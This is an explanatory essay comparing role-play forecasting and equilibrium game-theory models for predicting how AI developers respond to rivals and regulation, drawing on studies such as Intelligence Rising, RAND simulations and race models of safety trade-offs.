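# Role-play forecasting and equilibrium models for predicting how AI developers respond to rivals and regulation

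## What is being predicted, and two ways to predict it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Each developer's decisions therefore depend on what it expects its rivals to do and governments to demand. A legislator drafting a rule would like to know in advance how developers will respond, as would a developer considering whether to slow down.

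There are two formal ways to work that out. In role-play forecasting, people play the parties involved and a researcher records what they decide. An equilibrium model comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An analyst writes down what each party stands to gain or lose, then calculates a set of choices in which no party could do better by changing only its own. Most people instead read about the situation and guess, which forecasting researchers call unaided judgement.

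### Decisions, forecasts and explanations

The most visible decision is when to release a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly issued an internal "code red" that moved teams off other projects to answer Google's Gemini 3, according to The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*. The effort that goes into testing is harder to see from outside, but it is partly visible. Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn of 2026, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

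Other decisions concern governments more directly, such as whether to sign a voluntary code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. Developers and their trade associations also lobby. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes an industry campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters defended as necessary to beat China. A developer can also pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment (making models behave as people intend) and related projects.

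In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would do the same. Nobody can judge an answer to that question as a right or wrong forecast until the question has a deadline, a list of possible outcomes and a rule for telling which of them happened. For example, it could be rewritten as "By 31 March 2027, will OpenAI, Google or Meta announce that it has put off a pretraining run by four weeks or more?"

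Predictions are easier to check when their wording leaves out motives. The launch date of GPT-5.2 is on record, but its cause is disputed. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red. A prediction that OpenAI would release a new model by the end of 2025 would have been correct whether or not she was right, while a prediction that Gemini 3 would provoke the release would still be open to dispute.

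People also use role-play and models to explore scenarios, where the aim is to find out what could happen and which options the participants had overlooked. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), by the New Zealand forecasting researcher Kesten Green, measured only how often each method picked the decision that the parties actually made, and did not assess its value for "generating strategic ideas". Separating the two purposes is sensible, because players may learn a good deal from an exercise that ends in a surprise treaty between rivals even if the chance of such a treaty is one in a hundred.

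Explaining why developers race is different from predicting what they will do. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race with China helps to create one, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts more investment. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and blamed "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described an opposite force, a "Race to the Top" in which recruits and sometimes customers favour the more responsible company and its rivals then copy it. Both forces may well be real, but anyone who believes in both can explain a hurried release by the first and a delay by the second.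 Their view can't be scored as a forecast until they commit to which force will win in a particular case.

### The release game

Suppose two developers, A and B, have finished models of about equal strength. Without knowing the other's choice, each must decide whether to release now or test longer. If they make the same choice, they share the market, but their products are safer if both test. If only one releases, it takes most of the customers and the other gains little from testing longer. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

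| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases now** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A payoff is the number a model assigns to a party for an outcome. It represents everything the party cares about, including revenue, reputation and the danger that an undertested AI model does harm. The numbers here are invented, and for a single round only their order matters.

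If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by releasing, so A does better to release. If B releases, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by releasing, so A again does better to release. A party's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Releasing is A's best response in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had tested.

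Game theorists call that outcome an equilibrium, a set of choices in which each party's choice is a best response to the others, so nobody would gain by switching alone. If both developers release, one that switched to testing would drop from 1 to 0, so neither switches. If both test, either could go from 3 to 4 by releasing. If one releases and the other tests, the tester could go from 0 to 1 by releasing too. "Both release" is therefore the only equilibrium in this table. An equilibrium is not necessarily good or fair, and it may not have the largest total payoff. The table has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

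The argument holds even if A cares a great deal about safety, provided that the payoffs of 4 and 3 already include that care. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI chose to test longer even though rivals were close. An analyst can fit this decision to the equilibrium model by supposing that OpenAI's payoff from a bad release was lower than 4, but an analyst who sets the payoffs after seeing the decision has predicted nothing. To forecast with the model, the analyst has to set the payoffs beforehand, using evidence other than the decision itself.

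Small changes in the payoffs can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose Amodei's race to the top lowers a developer's payoff from 4 to 2 when it releases early while its rival is still testing, because recruits and customers can compare the two. The other payoffs stay the same. A now prefers testing if B tests (3 against 2), but still prefers releasing if B releases (1 against 0). There are now two equilibria, "both test" and "both release", and each is stable because each developer expects the other to keep to it. The calculation alone gives no reason to predict one over the other, so a forecaster needs more information, such as the developers' past habits or a public promise that both of them believe.

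Repetition can have a similar effect even with the original numbers. Developers release models several times a year, so A can punish B next time for what B does now. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight A gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if A is impatient or thinks the contest may soon end. Suppose both developers test as long as the other has always tested, but release early forever after the other releases early once. Keeping to this rule brings A 3 in every round, for a weighted total of 3/(1 − *w*). Breaking it brings A 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for a weighted total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when *w* is one third or more. So two developers that care enough about later rounds can both keep testing, with neither having reason to stop.

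Releasing early in every round is still an equilibrium, so the forecaster again has more than one answer to choose from. The good outcome also depends on the developers not knowing which round is the last. If both know, both release in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish anyone. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, but for a forecast of what developers will do, it matters more whether the developers believe there is one.

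Game theorists disagree about whether such a calculation should count as a forecast. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) quotes Robert Wilson of Stanford University, who held that game theory offers no specific answer to any specific situation and only draws attention to what one should take into account. It also quotes a textbook in which Avinash Dixit and Susan Skeath say that readers can use the theory to foresee what people will do. The economist Martin Shubik's reason for doubt applies directly to the release game. He wrote that formal game theory assumes players who know their environment completely, calculate accurately with almost no effort, and have clear goals that do not change during play.

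### Acting the game out

Green's 2002 procedure could be used for the release game with few changes. The organiser writes a neutral description of the situation: two models are ready, tests have turned up some worrying behaviour, and each company has heard rumours of the other's launch date. The roles might be a chief executive and a head of safety for each developer. Each player receives one role and takes it on before reading the description, then puts on a name badge and meets the others in character. Players may hold formal meetings or talk privately, and they may improvise as long as they stay in character and true to the description. After about an hour, each player chooses from a printed list the decision the group reached, or the one it would probably have reached with more time. The organiser then repeats the exercise with new groups. If seven out of ten groups end with both developers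 testing longer, the forecast is that both will test longer.

Green later named this method simulated interaction, because the people playing different parties have to deal with one another. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) distinguish it from imagining oneself alone in each party's place, which is closer to how an executive prepares for a negotiation.

Several things could happen in the role-play that the table leaves out. A's chief executive might call B's. In the single-round game a call changes nothing, because A gains by releasing no matter what B has promised. People who have just given their word may behave differently, and a role-play allows for that. The safety staff might also refuse to go along. OpenAI's September delay followed concerns that its own researchers had raised, whereas the table treats each developer as a single decision-maker.

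The players might also find a third option besides "release now" and "test longer". *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Anthropic sold one of its 2026 models in two forms. The company offered Fable 5.1, with full safeguards, to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restraints, only to vetted organisations.

If a regulator instead imposed a fine of 2 on every early release, the original 4 would become 2 and the 1 would become −1, so testing would be each developer's best response whatever the other did. A legislature could go further and remove an option. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum period, initially ten days, during which a developer could use a new model internally only for safety testing. A similar rule for public launches would remove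 "release now" from the payoff table.

An analyst can add any of this to a model, with a third row for the restricted release or a third player for the regulator, but has to think of it first. Role-players are somewhat less likely to miss such possibilities, but the advantage is smaller than it may seem, because Green's participants had to match the decision they reached to an option on his list. If the list doesn't include a restricted release, the recorded results won't show that anyone thought of it.

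At least one company has tried both methods on its own rivals. To predict how the firms in a newly divided wholesale market would behave, Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator, had its executives play the managers of the competing generators. The executives ignored the results because these clashed so badly with their own beliefs about the market. They then tried game theory, but it did not help. A Contact manager told Green in 2000 that the role-play had predicted what happened, to the company's detriment. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody had written down a forecast that could be checked.

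### How to score a forecast

Green's main measure is the share of forecasts that match the real decision. This share needs a baseline for comparison, and the lowest is chance, the probability of picking the real decision at random from the list of possible decisions. In the release game, each developer has two choices, so there are four possible outcomes and chance is 25 percent. Chance ranged from 17 to 33 percent across Green's lists and averaged 28 percent over the eight conflicts in his 2005 paper.

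Unaided judgement is a more practical bar, because it is what a formal method would have to replace. Green cites a 1987 survey of 59 forecasting practitioners on how their organisations predicted competitors' actions. Of these organisations, 85 percent used the opinions of experts, 8 percent formal game theory and 7 percent role-playing. To compare two methods he calculates the reduction in error. If people guessing are right 40 percent of the time and role-players 70 percent, the errors fall from 60 percent to 30, a reduction of one half. (In his own eight conflicts, none of them about AI, role-players were right about twice as often as game theorists.)

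Counting only correct forecasts treats all wrong ones as equally bad, which can be too harsh. In one of Green's cases, a steel company was choosing whether to buy zero, one or two new plants, and it bought two. A forecast of one would have been more useful to the plants' manufacturer than a forecast of zero, though both would have been wrong. Green therefore also asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast.

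AI developers rarely pause, so a forecaster who answers "no pause" every month will usually be right and will easily beat a coin toss without knowing anything. The fair baseline is how often developers have paused before. Past cases are also hard to reuse. Green disguised his conflicts and discarded the answers of anyone who recognised them, but nearly everyone who follows AI would recognise the launch of GPT-5.2 under another name. He also compiled most of his lists of options after the conflicts had ended, and asked for more research on unresolved conflicts. Researchers studying AI developers almost have to work that way, writing down the options and collecting forecasts before the companies decide.

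## The case for role-play

When one developer announces a delay, a rival responds, the first developer reacts to that response, and a regulator may step in before either has decided what to do. To predict the outcome, a forecaster has to guess each move in order. If each guess has an 80 percent chance of being right, four in a row will all be right only about 41 percent of the time. The predicted outcome will be right more often than that, because some wrong guesses still lead to the right outcome. In *Role Playing*, J. Scott Armstrong (2001) says decisions in conflicts are hard to forecast because uncertainty builds up in this way. He and Kesten Green recommend having people play the parties and make the moves themselves, so that each player only has to respond to what the other side has just done.

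Armstrong concluded that the advantage of role-play comes from the interaction between participants. He gave role descriptions to 48 pairs of people for two real disputes, one between an appliance maker and a supermarket chain, the other between the Dutch government and artists occupying a museum. The pairs discussed the dispute from the decision-makers' point of view and then predicted what would happen. Their predictions were almost the same as those of people who had seen no role descriptions, and less accurate than the results of groups that had met and argued in role. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites later work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which both experts and novices forecast badly when told to "put yourself in the other person's shoes". An analyst who tries alone to work out what Sam Altman would do is using the method that failed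 in these tests.

A role can also lead people to make choices they would reject as private individuals. Armstrong ran sessions in 12 countries in which players formed the board of Upjohn, a company whose drug Panalba the US Food and Drug Administration wanted off the market. Each board had 45 minutes to choose among five responses, from immediate recall to continued sales combined with legal and political action against a ban. None of the 83 boards withdrew the drug, and 76 percent chose to keep selling it and fight a ban, as the real company had. Among 71 people who answered a questionnaire as themselves, 2 percent chose that option. In a 1991 study that Armstrong cites, Brief and colleagues asked 44 people to vote alone in the role of a director, and 39 percent voted to remove the drug. When their subjects met as boards, no board voted for removal. This is the closest of Armstrong's cases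 to an AI developer facing a safety regulator, but nobody played the regulator, so it provides evidence about how boards decide and little evidence about how a company and a regulator bargain.

Armstrong expects role-play to help most when two sides are in conflict, the change at stake is large and there are few similar cases to look up. AI developers fit that description, except that there are more than two of them. Starting in 1908, Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict a party's presidential candidate, with participants representing many states and interest groups. In the 12 contests for which opinion polls also existed, the conventions and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times. Someone forecasting AI decisions would probably do better to role-play an exchange between two sides than to include every developer and government.

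### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether OpenAI would agree to a six-week pause in training if Anthropic proposed one privately and offered to do the same. The players, perhaps a chief executive and a head of research for each company, read their roles before anything else, as in Green's procedure. This matches the real situation, since executives already know which company they work for when they hear a proposal. In an experiment by Babcock and colleagues, outcomes differed between 47 pairs who read their roles before the facts of a legal case and 47 pairs who read them afterwards.

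The players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. Armstrong does not insist on a close match, because the little evidence he found suggested that casting is not critical. Most researchers have used two players for each party.

Then everyone reads a description of the situation. It should be about a page long, since players won't retain much more, and it has to cover what each party wants, how they have dealt with each other before, where they stand now and what they have to decide. Loaded words can push players one way. For example, "a joint safety pause" and "giving up the lead" could describe the same proposal. Armstrong suggests that researchers write descriptions independently and give them to different groups to see whether the wording changes the result.

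Each company's players talk among themselves before they meet the other side, and the meeting should resemble the real one. In Armstrong's sessions, two pairs of adversaries prepared for 20 minutes and then sat down at a conference table. Researchers have not settled whether to tell players to act as they would in that position or as they think the real person would. The choice can change the outcome substantially, so Armstrong would run some sessions each way and trust the forecast less if the results differ.

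After the meeting, each player records the decision separately, as Green's players did. A printed list of options like Green's makes the answers easier to count, but Armstrong would use an open-ended question when the possible decisions aren't obvious. Two or more people who don't know the purpose of the exercise would then classify the answers independently.

Armstrong treats the share of sessions that end in a given outcome as the probability of that outcome. If four out of five sessions end in a strike, he would predict an 80 percent chance of a strike. Players in the same session take part in the same meeting, so their answers amount to almost a single observation. He recommends about ten sessions, five with each of two descriptions, and more if the results vary a lot. Ten is still a small sample. If seven out of ten sessions end in a pause, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from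 roughly 40 to 89 percent, and that accounts only for chance variation between groups, not for a misleading description or the wrong players.

Armstrong saw little evidence that elaborate staging improves accuracy, and preferred to spend the money on more runs of a cheap version. Most designers of AI games have instead chosen elaborate staging and fewer runs.

### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented AI role-play takes about four hours to play and usually simulates ten to fourteen years. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived it after taking part in a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the game as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers, who play political leaders and technology executives.

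In an early version, eight players in four teams played the Chinese president and defence minister, their American counterparts, and the chief executive and head of the AI lab at both Tencent and Alphabet, Google's parent company. Later games kept the four teams, most often with two or three people in each, but varied the companies. By 2025 players could run OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

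Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing the others' choices, as in the release game. A team divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, which shows which advances depend on others. It also takes up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as poaching a rival's researchers or proposing a treaty. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that the limit of two makes attention scarce. Teams have a budget and three kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber) that help determine whether an action works. They can keep either their research or their policy actions secret, and the facilitator resolves those moves in private.

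The game depends heavily on the facilitator, who decides and narrates the results of the players' improvised actions, often with the help of dice. If the teams agree to slow down, the facilitator may privately ask each one whether it will comply or defect. US elections happen every second turn, and a dice roll adjusted for events in the game decides them. The teams compete over "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, another roll determines whether it is safe.

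Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their findings in 2024 and published them in *Futures* in 2025. They drew on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Staff of AI companies played four of the games, think tanks or non-profits played seven, and university classes played seven. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

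When all research was public, the technology companies almost always ended up racing. Their players spent a fair amount of time convincing both governments that AI safety mattered. According to the 2024 version of the paper, quoted in Axios, firms were "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". As they neared the most advanced systems, companies put most of their research capacity into building them first, then hurried to fill the gaps in safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it.

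No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. This is the paper's most striking result because many of the players came from circles that worry about that danger. Some teams paused earlier, before they had the final technology. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these pauses frequently led to better outcomes, though they call them "perhaps less realistic".

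Delays by AI companies look more realistic since the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI held back a model over safety concerns and Anthropic put off a training run. Both cases contradict a broad reading of the role-play games, that companies never delay. No real case has tested the narrower reading, that companies won't stop at the last moment when they are close to winning.

Governments in the games mostly reacted to harms that had already appeared. Global stability, tracked on a ten-point scale, typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity defected.

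### Rules, players and stakes

Some of these patterns result directly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early, so the game provides little evidence that governments would fall behind in reality. An American attempt to nationalise a company must pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why the Chinese team can nationalise companies more easily. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and their rulings varied on matters as important as how safe an advanced system was.

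A designer's beliefs also enter a game through its role sheets. *No Man's Land*, from Lux Capital, a venture capital firm that designs such games, introduces the fictional head of Awesome.Ai as a would-be social entrepreneur "in the Zuckerberg fashion". With that description, the designer has told the player a good deal about how to behave before the first round begins.

Still, the rules of Intelligence Rising don't account for everything that happened in the games. The organisers presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate, yet their players spent most turns planning together at one table. No rule prevented a team from delaying deployment either. After the early games, the facilitator revealed whatever had been secret and asked players to record any disagreement with the rulings, which Avin and colleagues considered crucial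 for challenging the facilitator's biases. A better check, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask for, would be for a different group to write its own game and see whether the same things happen. Equilibrium models also contain their authors' beliefs, but as written payoffs, so a critic can change one and recalculate, which isn't possible with a facilitator's snap judgement.

Another problem is that players may not understand the roles they are given. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had at least some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, but not of what the head of a technology company or an AI lab does, and those are the roles that matter for predicting developers. Later players knew more about AI but were still mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The facilitators were not sure that the players who seemed most confident in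 a role were playing it accurately. Even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

Armstrong answers this by citing a 1977 review by Mandel, which found that political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices. His own Panalba boards also mostly did what Upjohn had done. These results are reassuring for forecasts of ordinary corporate behaviour, but a drug company director defending a profitable product is easier to imagine than Dario Amodei, who warns the public about the technology his company builds. People who work on AI safety may also play a chief executive as the reckless figure they already fear. If they then chose to race, that would show what they expect from companies, which is a form of the unaided judgement that role-play is supposed to replace.

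Casting more senior people would help only if the organisers leave the main question open. At the Space Transformation Summit, eight leaders played AI chief executives or government bodies over four rounds of a Lux Capital game, according to the Aerospace Corporation. Their task was to reach AI milestones before China, so the exercise could not show whether they would have raced without being asked to.

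Players also have much less to lose than a real chief executive, who might lose the company or do irreversible harm by deploying an unsafe system. The problem gets worse near the end of a session, for the same reason that cooperation unravels in the release game when both developers know which round is the last. Some of the late defections in Intelligence Rising may therefore have more to do with the session ending than with AI. In their early games, Avin and colleagues tried to keep recklessness realistic with a rule that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had a 10 percent chance of really happening. The rule is sensible, but probably few players kept count.

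Experiments that Armstrong reviews suggest that imaginary stakes distort behaviour less than one might think. Kerr and colleagues led some student jurors to believe that their verdict would settle a real case of academic misconduct, while others knew that theirs would not count. One in 12 of the juries that believed the case was real found the defendant guilty, and none of the mock juries did. Mixon had 30 people act out Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a stranger electric shocks. Eighty percent of the role-players obeyed to the end, compared with 65 percent of Milgram's subjects, who believed that the shocks were real. Psychology students whom Milgram asked to predict the result guessed 1 percent. The role-play came far closer to the real result, but it erred in the direction the objection predicts, and neither experiment involved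 a rival who might win.

### Other exercises, and the trouble with scoring them

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, runs an exercise with a finer timescale. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. He played the AI system, which became more capable every round, including at training its successors. He saw at once that a superintelligence would make better plans than he could, a problem any human player would have. *AI 2027* lists wargames among its sources, along with trend extrapolations and expert feedback, so even if its predictions come true, nobody will be able to tell how much the wargames contributed.

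RAND, an American policy research organisation, has run hundreds of "Day After AGI" simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The players act as advisers to the US president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which the players first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said that it had crossed the AGI threshold and asked for direct government support.

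Participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, but their other advice depended on their beliefs. Those who saw falling behind China as the greater danger wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's, while those who put more weight on the safety risks were willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. This is a problem for Armstrong's relaxed view of casting, because if the players' opinions about AI decide the result, the share of runs that end in an accommodation will depend on whom the organiser invited.

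None of the players in those six runs represented a developer, so the runs are evidence about how a government might treat AI companies, and only indirectly about what the companies would do. RAND has used the same format for other crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in front of a simulated National Security Council committee. In *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants took part in ten exercises about an AI-designed virus. They were senior officials, analysts and subject experts, who are much closer to the real decision-makers than most players of Intelligence Rising. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) focuses more on companies, but it combines five exercises with interviews and a literature review to recommend what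 companies could do rather than predict what they will do.

Rich Girven of RAND says of the games that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness", so it would be unfair to fault them for not predicting, but that goal does limit their use to a forecaster. The published takeaways from the six China runs explain what influenced participants but don't give the number of groups that recommended each course of action. For Intelligence Rising, the facilitators filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games. To write the paper, each facilitator reread the forms from their own games and listed what stood out, and the group then sorted the notes into clusters. This process produces phrases such as "most games" and "quite a few", and forecasters can't calculate probabilities from those.

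Better records would be easy to keep. Facilitators already fill in a form ranking how prominent eleven themes were, including agreements between companies, and the form could also include a multiple-choice question for every player to answer before the debrief. Even with better records, a game that runs into the late 2030s can't be checked until then. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest narrower games about specific risks. A short session about one company's response to one rival's delay, repeated ten times, would give a forecast that anyone could check within months.

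## The case for equilibrium models: trading safety for speed

Ten role-play sessions about two companies reveal little about what five companies would do. To find out, the organiser would have to write new roles, recruit new players and run ten more sessions. An analyst with an equilibrium model only has to change one number and solve the equations again. The analyst can also change the model's written assumptions one at a time to see which of them produces the prediction. In the release game, for example, releasing early against a cautious rival was the better choice only because it had a payoff of 4 and the alternative had a payoff of 3.

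An equilibrium model can also cover situations that have never occurred. Game theorists worked out strategies for nuclear war without any past nuclear exchanges to study, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) proposes treating the contest between the United States and China the same way. Role-players can act out an unprecedented situation too, but they can rely only on intuition about how a company would behave a month before it expects to build AGI.

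### One choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reduces the AI race to a single decision. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the J. Scott Armstrong who studied role-play.) Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

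A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the team's enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, which is a strong simplification for companies as different as Meta and Anthropic.

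Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The runner-up can still win if it takes fewer precautions, but its safety level has to be lower than the leader's by more than *D*. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can win with a level just under *s* − *D*, and that is also roughly its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when

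*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to *D*/*e*, or to 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. It has no reason to choose less safety, since it would win anyway and would only increase its risk.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the runner-up would need a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff of about 0.2. If it lets the leader win, the runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader had chosen 0.8, the runner-up could have won with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff higher than the 0.32 it would get by losing. This result matches the paper's formula. The leader accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster even with a lead of almost a third of the safety scale, and would accept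 90 percent with a lead of 0.06.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even their own. In 2013 they thought the second case was close to the truth, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The table applies their formulas to three races. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and *µ*, so a higher *µ* makes skill count for more and cutting corners for less.

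| Chance of disaster if each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 0.6, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.6, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| only its own | 58% | 75% | 33% |
| everyone's | 48% | 72% | 42% |

In all three races, teams are safest when they can't tell whether they are ahead or behind. Cutting safety a little then raises a team's chance of winning only slightly, and it adds risk whenever the team would have won anyway. When capabilities are public, a close runner-up knows that a small cut would win the race for certain, so the leader must cut safety too to stay ahead. Public information also allows a leader with a large lead to be careful, but close races are more common than large leads when capabilities are spread evenly.

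Armstrong and colleagues say in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know, but they acknowledge in the body of the paper that the opposite can happen. Their formulas show this in both races with an enmity of 0.6, where teams that know everyone's capability are somewhat safer than teams that know only their own. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager raise a more basic objection in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They find that revealing capabilities can make rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, or harder if they learn that they are close. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees victory. Before warning a regulator that published test scores will speed up the race,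 a forecaster should ask how much a difference of a few points affects who wins.

The same equations can show the effect of a new rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Some of the winner's money then goes to causes the loser also cares about, so losing hurts less, and the effect on the race is the same as lowering everyone's enmity. Suppose the teams pledge half the prize, and each team values the prize at 1 if it keeps it, 0.6 if it is donated and 0.4 if a rival keeps it. By Bova and colleagues' formula, enmity falls from 0.6 to 0.375, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.4, so both would want to sign.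 This assumes that the winner keeps the promise, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with that much money might be able to obstruct the courts.

### Many rounds and a prize at the end

Real developers also earn money during the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Safe work costs *c*. Unsafe work costs nothing and is *s* times as fast, where *s* now stands for speed instead of safety. In each round the developers divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The table gives the payoffs from a simplified version in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), with *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1.5.

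| Payoff to the developer in the row | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | *b*/2 − *c* = 1 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

In a single round, unsafe work is the best response whatever the rival chooses, as in the release game, but here two unsafe developers also do better than two safe ones (2 each against 1 each). Safety is rewarded only at the end, because an unsafe developer has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize, *B*.

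In one of Han and colleagues' main examples, the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds of safe work, so the prize is worth 100 a round and the market income hardly matters. With *p* at 0.6, the average payoffs per round change to these:

| Payoff to the developer in the row | Rival always works safely | Rival always works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Always works safely** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always works unsafely** | 61 | 30.8 |

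The payoffs now rank in the same order as in the release game. Each developer prefers to work unsafely whatever the other does, and both end up with 30.8 when they could have had 51.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something else, rather than assuming that developers calculate best responses. In a large population of this kind, the strategy that spreads is the one that does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

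When the prize is this large, two thresholds for *p* summarise the results. Two safe developers share the prize, while two unsafe ones share it *s* times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. Safety is therefore better for both when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 0.33 here. Copying favours safety only at an even higher *p*, above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival.

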